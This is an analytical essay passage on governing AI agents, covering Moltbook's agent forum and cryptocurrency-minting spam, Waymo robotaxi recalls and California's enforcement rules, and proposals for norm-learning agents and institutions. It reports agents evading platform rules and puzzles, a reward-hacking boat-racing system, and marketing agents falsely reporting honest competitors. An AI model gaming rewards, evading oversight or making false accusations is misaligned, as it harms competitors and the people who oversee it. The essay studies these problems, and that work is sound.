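On Reddit, an author who is challenged sometimes returns and corrects the post. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) compared five pairs of similar communities on Reddit and Moltbook and found that this almost never happened on Moltbook, where the rate of direct repair, judged by wording, was 0.0%.

The agents that wrote the posts may never have read the objections. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of post authors never commented in their own threads, and until about 1 March Moltbook's checklist had no step for looking at replies. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* tested individual models and found that making the challenge visible increased repairs in every model tested. Moltbook's change in March made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, but post authors took part in 12.7% of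 threads in the four days of data after the change, compared with 13.1% before.

Agents did not seem to learn from approval either. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) tested whether an agent's next posts became more like its earlier successful posts than its unsuccessful ones. On average they moved towards neither, and the results largely overlapped with those from randomly shuffled data. Even if warnings resemble human disapproval, they cannot sustain a norm in Anagnou and Salge's sense if they change nobody's behaviour.

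### When posts became transactions

In early February, outside developers adapted a scheme from Bitcoin so that agents could obtain tokens by posting on Moltbook. They called their version MBC-20 and built a separate website that scanned Moltbook for posts in a certain format. An agent that posted a short line of code requesting 100 units of a token received them, and its owner could later claim them as a cryptocurrency. Ayan, who documents the scheme, found that owners quickly configured their agents to take part. On 9 February, 96% of the 371,221 posts were MBC-20 transactions.

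Moltbook's designers modelled a post as a contribution to a conversation. The platform represented posts only in terms of authors, communities and votes, so it could not distinguish a minting request from any other post. The fish auction in Blanes avoided this problem because the institution alone decided what each message meant, whereas anyone outside Moltbook could attach a new consequence to a message the platform permitted.

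Only 8.2% of the transactional posts received any comment, so other agents could hardly have enforced a norm against them. The platform's operators had evidently noticed the posts by 14 February, when they added a line to the instructions: "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general." The rule covered m/general, the site's largest community, but did not restrict minting in the communities devoted to it, two of which account for more than 400,000 posts in Ayan's data.

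Zerhoudi and colleagues discovered the change by comparing archived copies of the files. They found that daily cryptocurrency posts in m/general fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167, and cite this as part of their evidence that hard constraints work on agents while soft guidance does not. But the cryptocurrency share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that other posts in m/general, which the rule did not cover, fell by 79% over the same period. If cryptocurrency posts would also have fallen by 79% without the rule, the rule removed only about 900 of the 19,900 daily posts that disappeared.

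The rule was also written in English, so it worked only on agents that read it and whose owners had not instructed them to do otherwise. Zhang and colleagues found one operation that posted the same minting request 2,411 times under 136 agent names. Such an operator has a financial reason to ignore the rule, and a simple script would never read it.

The cryptocurrency posts soon returned. On 25 February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before a post became fully visible, and relaxed its advice about following other agents. In the next week, the share of m/general posts about cryptocurrency rose from 15.1% to 53.1%. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the agents got past the puzzle or exploited the looser advice. The puzzle checks whether the poster is an AI agent, so it does not stop agents whose owners want them to mint tokens.

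The minting wave also makes the clearest result in *Form Without Function* harder to interpret. After Moltbook capped newcomers' activity on 8 February, agents' average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. But Ayan counted 73,750 agents posting for the first time on 9 February alone, when nearly all posts were minting requests, and minting agents had little reason to comment. Average first-day posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57, still above the cap of three.

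Direct intervention by the platform had a bigger effect in another case. Li found four accounts that together produced 32% of all comments, often less than a second apart. After Moltbook intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%.

### What disapproval among agents is good for

Manik and Wang think visible replies, reputations and lasting identities could add a layer of safety alongside constraints on the models themselves. Some of the evidence supports this. Defensive replies to attacks outnumbered compliant ones, and agents posted warnings without being paid. A comment can also raise a concern that no rule mentions, whereas the designed mechanisms in the previous section accept only reports against named offenders.

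The evidence against relying on such warnings is stronger. Agents were more than twice as likely to discuss an attack philosophically as to warn about it, and the target of a warning could ignore it without penalty. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether agents that seem to share beliefs are coordinating or reproducing patterns from their training data. Warnings may also be reproduced this way, and an agent that imitates human caution may miss dangers that people have not written about. Imitation is less of a problem for familiar dangers, because a copied warning about a scam can still be correct.

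Warnings may therefore be more useful to a moderator than to the agents they address. If one post in thirty were an attack, attacks drew the numbers of comments and warnings that Zhang and colleagues measured, and 1% of replies to harmless posts were mistaken warnings, about 35% of all warnings would be on attack posts. A moderator who followed the warnings would then find attacks far faster than by reading posts at random. If warnings made up the same share of replies to harmless posts as to attacks, only 7% of them would be on attack posts. Owners could also flood the site with false warnings once they knew that moderators relied on them.

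*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (November 2026) concludes that Moltbook is a valuable large-scale testbed but offers limited evidence about agents' autonomy or individual goals. That uncertainty matters a great deal to anyone who expects agents elsewhere to develop norms unaided, but less to a moderator, who can remove a scam without knowing whether a person wrote it.

### Proposals for institutions

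Ruan (2026) argues in *Governance by Design* that agent societies spanning the internet need a set of institutions. Ruan bases the design on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that any lasting society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan subdivides each of these functions into the same four, which gives sixteen institutions. They include a legislature, a judicial body that interprets the rules, and a body that enforces them with graduated sanctions.

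Ruan then checked the OpenClaw ecosystem, including Moltbook, against 64 yes-or-no items. At most 19% of the items were present, or between 17% and 30% under different assumptions, and no institution coordinated with any other. The minting episode fits this finding. The operators could write a rule, but it named no penalty, and agents had no recognised body to ask whether a transaction was a legitimate post.

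Listing the missing institutions does not explain why strangers' agents would obey them. Ruan concedes that Parsons's theory assumes a tendency towards integration, whereas deceptive agents will treat institutions as obstacles to get around. The proposal therefore calls for economic penalties and cryptographic enforcement, which do not depend on goodwill. Penalties would still work only if each agent had an owner who could not escape them by registering another agent.

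The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published in September 2026 after a workshop with the Brookings Institution, starts with this problem. It recommends standard agent IDs and registries of models so that somebody can be held accountable. It also calls for tests of how agents behave together, continuous monitoring with automated containment, channels for reporting incidents early, and incentives such as liability and insurance.

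Moltbook already has crude versions of several of these, including verification through X, a community for bug reports, and terms that make owners responsible for their agents. Better IDs could have shown whether the 136 names in the minting operation had one owner, and automated containment could have slowed the posts within minutes. Someone would still have had to decide whether minting was a misuse of the forum, and in which communities.

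## Robotaxis and traffic law

Road traffic has the institutions that Moltbook lacked: a written code, police who look for violations, and agencies that can take an operator off the road. But legislators wrote the code for human drivers and left much to the drivers' common sense. Robotaxis, which software drives with nobody at the wheel, have to follow the same code without that common sense.

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company operates in 15 US cities. By September 2025 it was making over a million passenger trips a month in California alone, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

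This system is only partly open. A company needs a permit to run driverless cars in California, so outsiders cannot simply add their own agents, and Waymo owns every car in its fleet. But regulators cannot see how the software makes its decisions unless the company tells them, and public streets produce situations that nobody has listed. Enforcement therefore works on two levels, since the state can penalise the company and the company can change what all its cars do.

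### Traffic rules in formal logic

Researchers have translated parts of several countries' traffic codes into temporal logic, the same language that Alechina and colleagues used for guards. Many rules fit it well. In Texas, a driver who meets a stopped school bus with its signals on must stop, and may not go on until the bus moves off, the bus driver waves the car on, or the signals go off. In the four-slot formula from the first section, this becomes

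$$(busStopped \wedge signalsOn;\ F(passing);\ busMoving \vee driverWaves \vee signalsOff;\ fine)$$

A car breaks this norm at a definite moment, so a monitor with a clear view can check for violations. Most of the facts concern lights and movement, which sensors can detect. *driverWaves* is harder to detect, because a bus driver may make the same movement to greet a child.

Terms such as "when safe" are harder. California's Vehicle Code requires a driver to stop at a dead traffic light and then lets the driver go on with caution when it is safe. To write this as a formula, a programmer has to choose numbers. One option is to let the car go only if every vehicle on the crossing road is far enough away:

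$$d > v\,(t_{clear} + m)$$

Here $d$ is the other vehicle's distance, $v$ is its speed, $t_{clear}$ is the time the car needs to clear the junction, and $m$ is a safety margin. If the car needs 4 seconds, the margin is 2 seconds and traffic approaches at 13 metres per second (about 30 mph), the nearest vehicle must be more than 78 metres away.

A monitor can check this condition, but it is stricter than the law. If vehicles keep coming at intervals of less than 78 metres, the robotaxi never moves, even though each of those vehicles must also stop at the dead light. A human driver would notice that the next car was slowing down, and go. Software can do the same only by predicting what the other driver intends, so whether the robotaxi complies with the law would depend on a prediction.

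A police officer's gesture raises a different problem because it creates a norm on the spot, which can override the traffic lights. An officer who raises a hand means "stop until I tell you otherwise", but the gesture expresses only "stop", and drivers infer the rest. A programmer has to encode the "until" condition explicitly as the norm's deadline.

### Passing school buses

In the 2025–26 school year, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

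The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo later gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its engineers had programmed the cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

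That feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The problem began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September and which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo attributes the problem to those predictions, not to a change in the rules about buses or obstruction. The fact *impeding* became true in situations where it had been false, so a previously harmless rule started to override a more important one.

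This resembles the case of the care robot that could not obey both the family and the physician, but the conflict here was only apparent. A bus with its stop arm out is not about to leave, so a stopped car does not block it.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it before its stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers analysed a rise in such events and identified the cause. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so that avoiding obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus. The company linked 12 citations but no collisions to the defect.

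On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. A software recall is a formal record of a defect and its remedy. Waymo had finished installing the remedy more than three weeks earlier, so no car had to go back to a garage. The process was much like the norm revision in the simulated motorway traffic, except that people made the revisions.

In a letter reported by The Robot Report, the Austin school district counted five more violations after Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. The district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Government Technology. Some of the five violations may have happened while Waymo was still rolling out the updates to its fleet.

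That excuse cannot apply to later violations. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles.

The fact that most incidents came after the update is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo completed the fix. If the reports run up to the start of the query, they cover about nine months of school after the fix. Even if the update had cut monthly violations by three-quarters, slightly more than half of all incidents would have come after it. The figure does show that the update left a substantial problem unsolved, but judging how much it helped would require knowing how many buses Waymo's cars met before and after.

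The recall also addressed only one cause of the behaviour, which can have several. A car might, for example, fail to detect the stop arm or misjudge which lanes have to stop. In its query, NHTSA therefore asks about the "cause(s)" of the later incidents and the remedy.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

The next recall followed a similar course. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where work was in progress.

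NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the Bay Area events. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause is like the one in the school-bus recall, where the software also put a sensible norm ahead of one that should have outranked it.

Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles and had updated all of them by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and changed the vehicles' priorities. Waymo also got better at identifying planned closures in advance and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

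In the most general part of the remedy, a car now slows down if it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone. This norm requires only an estimate that the usual classification could be wrong, not a correct classification, so it can help with layouts of cones and signs that no engineer has seen.

It was not enough to prevent eight more closed-lane incidents involving Waymo cars between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In the incident that drew the most attention, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates it to 5 November, while Rivers's chronology suggests 9 November.

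California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the incursions had recurred despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed a recall of its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles over closed lanes, but it was still working on the fix. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

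Withdrawing robotaxis from freeways is a form of regimentation because it prevents violations by removing the situations in which they could occur. Every permit is based on an *operational design domain*, a description of the roads, weather and other conditions in which the manufacturer's cars can drive. If the software is unreliable in part of that domain, the company or the regulator can remove that part. A car that never enters a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, even if its software would fail to recognise the closure. However, passengers lose a service that worked on most trips.

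### Police signals and dark traffic lights

The second cause of the freeway ban was an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, where highway patrol officers were carrying out a traffic break. In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to keep traffic behind them. Officers use it to clear debris or protect the scene of an accident. A Waymo car tried to get past and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

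In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls also being confused by a first traffic break, but staying behind the zigzagging police car because its driver was obviously not inviting a race. Drivers' general legal duty to obey police officers covers traffic breaks, but a robotaxi can obey only if its software can recognize the zigzagging as an order.

Waymo's other recall of 19 November, also for 4,488 vehicles, concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision behind it. A car had followed an officer's directions, but then its view of the officer was temporarily blocked. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The officer's order had no deadline, and the crash apparently happened because the software let the order lapse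 when it lost sight of the officer, whereas a human driver would assume that the officer was still there behind a passing truck. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 turned off traffic lights across much of the city, a situation that the law explicitly covers. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one of those calls was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Waymo has since updated its software to handle dark signals better.

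Stopping is the usual safe response when a robotaxi's software cannot determine what to do, and it does little harm when only one car stops at a junction. But when hundreds of cars running the same software stop on the same evening, they block streets that fire engines need, and they all need help from the same company's staff. Testing one car at a traffic light that has lost power does not reveal either problem.

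### Which situations were unforeseen

Waymo does not publish its internal model, so the following sorting is partly inference from what the cars did and from the recall reports.

| Situation | Nearest kind of unforeseen state | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| stopped school bus | misjudged: the rule against obstructing buses defeated its own purpose | yes |
| closed ramps in Phoenix | indistinguishable: the software treated a closed ramp like an open one | yes, the closures were planned |
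| coned-off lanes in the Bay Area | indistinguishable, misjudged or both | yes |
| traffic break | probably indistinguishable from slow traffic | yes, the practice is routine in California |
| officer hidden from view | indistinguishable: hidden and departed officers looked alike | yes, but easy to overlook |
| dark signals across a city | missing, at the level of the whole fleet | each signal yes, the combined effect less so |

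Most of these situations were foreseeable, but the software handled them badly. School buses, roadworks and power cuts are ordinary parts of driving, and a designer listing difficult situations would have included all three. Waymo presumably did, since its software already had special behaviour for school buses.

However, the engineers have a reasonable defence, because the instances of an easily foreseen category can still be hard to foresee. Roadworks can involve cones, barrels, signs, trucks or a worker with a flag, in more arrangements than anybody can list. The school-bus failure arose only when two rules and a new prediction method interacted, and each part may have looked correct when tested alone.

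Other people can also create unforeseen states on purpose. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The cars' software could surely represent a traffic cone, but probably not one sitting on the car itself.

### California's rules for driverless cars

Until 2026, California's DMV could formally penalize a company that broke its rules only by suspending or revoking its permit. It did this to just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. When Cruise's robotaxis blocked emergency responders in August 2023, the DMV considered a full suspension too drastic and instead negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. That October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise lost its driverless permits after claims that it had misrepresented the crash to officials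 by pausing the video before the dragging.

AB 1777, a 2024 state law, and the regulations described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) give officials more options. The DMV adopted the regulations on 28 April 2026, and their main provisions on police and emergency services took effect on 1 July.

A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* to the manufacturer, since there is no driver to cite. In the notice, the officer identifies the car, the alleged violation, the time and the place, and confirms that the automated system was driving. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, hands it to a company representative or sends it to the company.

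The manufacturer must then forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the incident as dangerous. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) states that the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that misses these deadlines. The DMV can also request video and data on speed, braking and steering.

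The notice only records a violation. The DMV punishes companies through their permits, and it no longer has to choose between doing nothing and shutting a company down. It can reduce the number of cars, bar driving on particular roads or in particular weather, shorten the hours of operation, or require a person in the car. The freeway ban is one of these restrictions.

Such restrictions also push the company to revise its software, because it can have them lifted by submitting data showing that it has corrected the problem. A driver, by contrast, can settle a fine without changing anything. But the DMV depends on the company both to write the revision and to explain what went wrong.

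New reporting requirements provide some of the evidence. The DMV used to learn about stranded cars only from social media and news reports. Manufacturers must now report every case in which a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it. The report must include how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the manufacturer's cars were stranded at once. The last item reveals fleet-wide failures, such as the one during the power cut.

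Manufacturers must also answer a dedicated phone line for emergency officials within 30 seconds, and their cars must have a voice link that reaches remote staff equally fast. Those staff must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it. A firefighter can then explain an unusual situation in ordinary English to someone who can pass on instructions in a form the car can use. The rule would have prohibited the 53-minute hold, but a company would have to keep far more staff ready than it usually needs to comply during a citywide failure.

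The most unusual provision lets local emergency officials create a new norm on the spot. An official can send manufacturers an electronic *geofencing* order, which marks an area on the map as closed to their cars. The manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the order, and no further cars may enter until the incident is over. In the report's notation, the order is

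$$(orderActive;\ F(inArea);\ incidentOver;\ permitAction)$$

and the official decides what the area is and when the incident ends. Strictly, a car already inside when the order arrives needs time to get out, so the prohibition on being there has to begin after a short delay.

A geofencing order solves a problem from the earlier cases, in which the warehouse monitor needed a new term for a person on the floor and the fish auction had no message for spoiled fish. An official who sees a gas leak or a fallen power line decides that cars should stay away and marks the area on a map. Every robotaxi's software can already represent such an area, so it needs no new term for the hazard. A hand signal can give a similar order, but the car has to interpret it.

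The official can choose any area, but the only kind of norm available is "keep out". The official still has to use the voice link or a gesture to order robotaxis to drive on the left for the next hour, or to let an ambulance use the wrong side of the road.

An order to leave an area creates an obligation that robotaxis may be unable to meet. During the San Francisco power cut, many of them would have had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out, and they had been stopping at such junctions. AB 1777 partly provides for this by allowing emergency officials to move a car themselves or cause it to move, which is practical for one car in front of a fire station but not for several hundred.

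### Whether notices need fines

The State Assembly's background paper says that there are no specified penalties for receiving a notice and that it is unclear how the DMV would respond. By contrast, a human driver who gets a traffic ticket has to pay a fine and loses their licence after enough violations.

The procedure also relies on the manufacturer to send the DMV the notice of its own violation. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV might never learn of a notice that the manufacturer withheld. A manufacturer that withholds a notice could lose its permit, but by the deterrence condition from the simulated market, even that penalty does little if detection is unlikely. An easy fix would be for the police to send a copy directly to the DMV.

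A conventional fine would probably change little. At 500 dollars each, the 25 recorded violations in Austin and Atlanta would have cost Waymo 12,500 dollars, which is negligible for a company of its size. The experiments with purchasing assistants suggested that a small fine can even make a violation look like something an agent may buy.

The better argument for notices is that they can lead to corrections across a whole robotaxi fleet, while a ticket to a human driver corrects that driver at most. A well-documented violation by one Waymo car can help engineers find a fault that thousands of cars share, and they can correct it in all of them within two weeks, as they did with the first school-bus fault. A record of violations can also justify restricting the company's permit, which costs it far more than a fine would.

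November's freeway ban only partly supports this argument. The DMV acted within a week of the latest incursion and relied on a record of earlier ones, so repeated violations had consequences even without a fine. But the DMV cited the incidents themselves as the reason for its decision, and it is unclear whether any notice of noncompliance influenced it.

The school bus cases show that recording violations does not always stop them. By December 2025, the violations had led to citations, a letter from the school district, a federal investigation and a recall. They continued, and another eleven months passed before NHTSA formally questioned the remedy. A record is sufficient only if an official checks it after each fix and can restrict the service if violations continue. California's DMV now has the data and the power to do this in California, but the Austin and Atlanta incidents happened outside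 its jurisdiction.

### Violations and crashes

The fleet committing these violations crashes much less often than human drivers do. Waymo's cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes, according to company figures that Rivers repeats. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its rate of crashes injuring pedestrians is one-twelfth the human rate.

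The national totals are also small. From 2021 to mid-2026, companies reported to NHTSA 218 injury crashes involving automated vehicles, seven of them serious, and two deaths. About 40,000 people die on US roads every year. Human drivers cover far more miles, so these totals cannot show that robotaxis are safer, and the comparison of rates is more informative.

Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission that its published comparison with human drivers covers surface streets. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about freeways, where the cars recently entered closed lanes.

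The violations still matter when the crash rate is low. A driver can pass a stopped school bus many times without hitting anyone, because usually no child is crossing. The law requires every driver to stop so that children can cross safely without having to judge which drivers will, and workers behind a row of cones similarly rely on drivers to stay out. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are separately investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

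Robotaxi violations are also correlated in a way that human violations are not. Seven cars drove into the same kind of closure on one day in May because they shared the same software. An average over millions of miles gives little warning of such a failure, because it can stay excellent until the day many cars make the same mistake where people are working.

The crash data are most useful for deciding how severe a sanction should be. If Waymo's figures hold for the trips in question, banning its whole service would move passengers into cars that crash more often, and could cause more injuries than the violations would have. No similar comparison supports keeping the cars on freeways. California's order took them off freeways but let the service continue on surface streets. Previously, the only options were full operation and suspension.

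## Interpreting institutions and norm-learning agents: a proposal for gaps in rules

In most of the cases so far, people closed a gap in the rules after someone had noticed it. Amazon's engineers built a vest, Fishmarket's designers wrote a tie-breaking rule, and Californian officials can now order robotaxis out of an area. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that there will always be more such gaps. When no written rule fits, they want AI agents to work out what the people around them would condemn, as people do.

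### Contracts with missing terms

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, start their argument with contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party owes and earns for every action in every possible situation. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" looks complete but omits exceptions the parties presumably want, such as excusing the seller from delivering if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer from paying if the peas are rotten.

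Some gaps arise because nobody can think of everything, and because thinking and drafting cost money. Others concern facts that a court could not verify. People also leave gaps on purpose, since they may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or expect a judge to decide later with better information. A party that knows about a risk may keep quiet because raising it would give away something valuable.

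Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar gaps in reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around targets that earned points without finishing the race.

Adding terms can make things worse. If a school pays teachers by test scores, which are easy to measure, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but it is harder to reward it for letting other drivers merge. A strong reward for speed may therefore make the car less likely to let them in.

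The main example is a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. A vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. The worker knows that law and custom add *implied terms* to the contract. Breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job, or feeling ashamed.

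A fixed rule against breaking vases would not be enough. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, the worker should probably let the vase break. If the patients hold the vase sacred and think that breaking it will slow their recovery, perhaps not. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want to give the robot the ability to predict a community's reactions instead of a list of its values. In the simplest version, the robot would subtract the predicted disapproval from its reward:

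$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda \Pr(\text{the community condemns } a \text{ in } s)$$

Suppose a box is worth 10 and $\lambda$ is 100. If the robot predicts a 90% chance of condemnation, breaking the vase to deliver the box scores −80. If the box is for a trauma patient and the predicted chance is 3%, breaking the vase scores 7. The robot's decision now depends on the prediction and on the designer choosing a sensible $\lambda$.

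### Punishment that needs company

A community's reactions are predictable only if they follow a pattern. Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast proposed an explanation for such patterns in 2012, and *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) turns it into a design for AI agents.

In the model, ordinary members of a group punish people who have not harmed them personally, by criticising them, refusing to deal with them or excluding them, so no police force is needed. This *third-party punishment* leaves the punisher worse off in some way and often achieves little unless others join in, so the members need a reason to punish and a way to agree on what to punish.

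A *classification institution* provides the agreement by sorting behaviour into punishable and not punishable. It can be an unwritten understanding, such as the one that leads drivers to honk at somebody who won't let others merge, or it can be a chief, a group of elders or a court. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medieval Iceland, where a "lawspeaker" declared the rules and private individuals enforced them.

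People will spend effort on enforcing an institution's rulings only if they expect others to do so too. In the model, this requires several attributes:

- *Generality*: the rules cover kinds of behaviour, so members can apply them to cases that the institution has not yet decided.
- *Clarity*: members who read a rule separately reach the same conclusion.
- *Stability*: what was punishable yesterday is usually punishable today, so members can plan.
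- *Neutrality and impersonal reasoning*: the outcome doesn't depend on who the parties are, so a member who dislikes one ruling still has a reason to support the next.
- *Openness*: members can bring the institution their own information and arguments.
- *Uniqueness*: no second body classifies the same behaviour differently.

Most of these also appear in legal philosophers' accounts of the rule of law. Hadfield and Weingast justify them on practical grounds, arguing that people stop enforcing the rulings of an institution that lacks them. But general rules leave some cases unclear, so the institution has to keep making decisions after it has published its rules.

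### Two operators and one ruling

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, run robots in one warehouse. One of C's robots drives past a fallen worker at full speed, which no rule forbids. A and B own the chargers and could refuse to serve C's robots. Each company that refuses loses 1 in fees. If both refuse, C has to reprogram its robots, which is worth 3 to A and 3 to B. If only one refuses, C uses the other's chargers and changes nothing.

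| Payoffs to A, B | B refuses | B keeps serving |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **A keeps serving** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If A thinks that B will refuse with probability $p$, refusing is worth $3p - 1$ to A, so A should refuse only if $p$ is above one third. If each company puts the chance that the other will refuse at 25%, refusing is worth −0.25, so neither refuses and C goes unpunished, even if both are appalled by what C's robot did.

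Now a safety board that both companies recognise publishes a ruling that driving past a casualty at speed is punishable. If each company now thinks the other is 90% likely to refuse, refusing is worth 1.7. The ruling does not change any number in the table. It works because it is public, so A knows that B has heard it and that B knows the same about A. A confidential letter to A would not have had this effect. Sarkar and colleagues describe such an institution as implementing a *correlated equilibrium*, in which everybody acts on a shared signal and nobody gains by ignoring it while the others follow it.

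A bad ruling would coordinate the companies just as well. If the board ruled that stopping for a casualty was punishable, A and B could end up punishing careful robots. Anagnou and Salge cite a 1992 result by Boyd and Richerson that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group. The model covers why people follow an institution, but not whether its rulings are wise.

The example also depends on both companies having to refuse before C reprograms its robots. If one refusal were enough, each company would prefer to let the other do the refusing. Why people punish others when doing so leaves them worse off is an open question in the behavioural sciences, and Sarkar and colleagues list incentives among the topics they did not examine closely.

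### Normative competence and the institutions it needs

An agent that enters such a community needs to infer socially enforced expectations from interaction and adjust to them, an ability that *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls normative competence. It has to notice a sanction, work out which behaviour caused it, and act differently next time.

Proponents have given this a formal definition. Let $\theta$ stand for a normative environment, meaning what a community punishes and how. Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the payoff, sanctions included, of an agent with behaviour $\pi$. The agent is competent to within $\varepsilon$ over a range of environments if

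$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[V_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - V_\theta(\pi)\right] \leq \varepsilon$$

where $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best behaviour for an agent that knows the environment from the start. If an agent can learn some rule only by breaking it, $\varepsilon$ cannot be zero.

A competent agent is good at avoiding punishment, but it may still break rules when nobody is looking. Proponents therefore also want compliance, which they measure by counting all of an agent's punishable acts, punished or not.

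Agents learn norms on the spot because norms vary and change. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* points out that designers have trained agents on texts such as children's stories, and that stories from even ten years ago may reflect norms that people have since dropped.

The research agenda also calls for institutions that AI agents can consult. Some would extend existing ones. For example, the authorities that certify websites could also certify that an agent meets a standard of behaviour, and reputation systems like those of online marketplaces could record how it has acted. The most ambitious proposal is a new *model specification institution*, in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write down what a community expects of agents. The institution would publish worked examples for training and answer agents' questions while they work.

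Suppose an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a retailers' association has published a specification that such agents must not yield to political pressure. A local politician urges the agent to drop a supplier. If the politician's reason is that the supplier opposed their re-election, the agent can work out on its own that it should refuse. The answer is less clear if the politician accuses the supplier of unfair labour practices, because the accusation may be true and relevant. The agent could then send the question to a human jury, or to software that predicts a jury's verdict and that people regularly check against real verdicts.

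Proponents also want agents to take part in punishment, for instance by refusing to trade with firms that ignore court orders. They worry that people would have less reason to behave well if their business partners were AI agents that overlooked misconduct. But agents can misuse this power, as the marketing agents did when they reported honest competitors to get rid of them. A duty to punish would need checks on false accusations. A classification institution doesn't provide those by itself, since it decides which acts are punishable and not who committed them.

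### What a pointless rule can teach

Köster and colleagues tested whether agents can learn to enforce and obey norms from rewards alone. Twelve neural networks learned to forage on a grid, eight at a time, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each of the 24 kinds of berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate it, every further berry was worth 1 point instead of 4. This delay makes it very hard for a learner to connect the loss to the berry.

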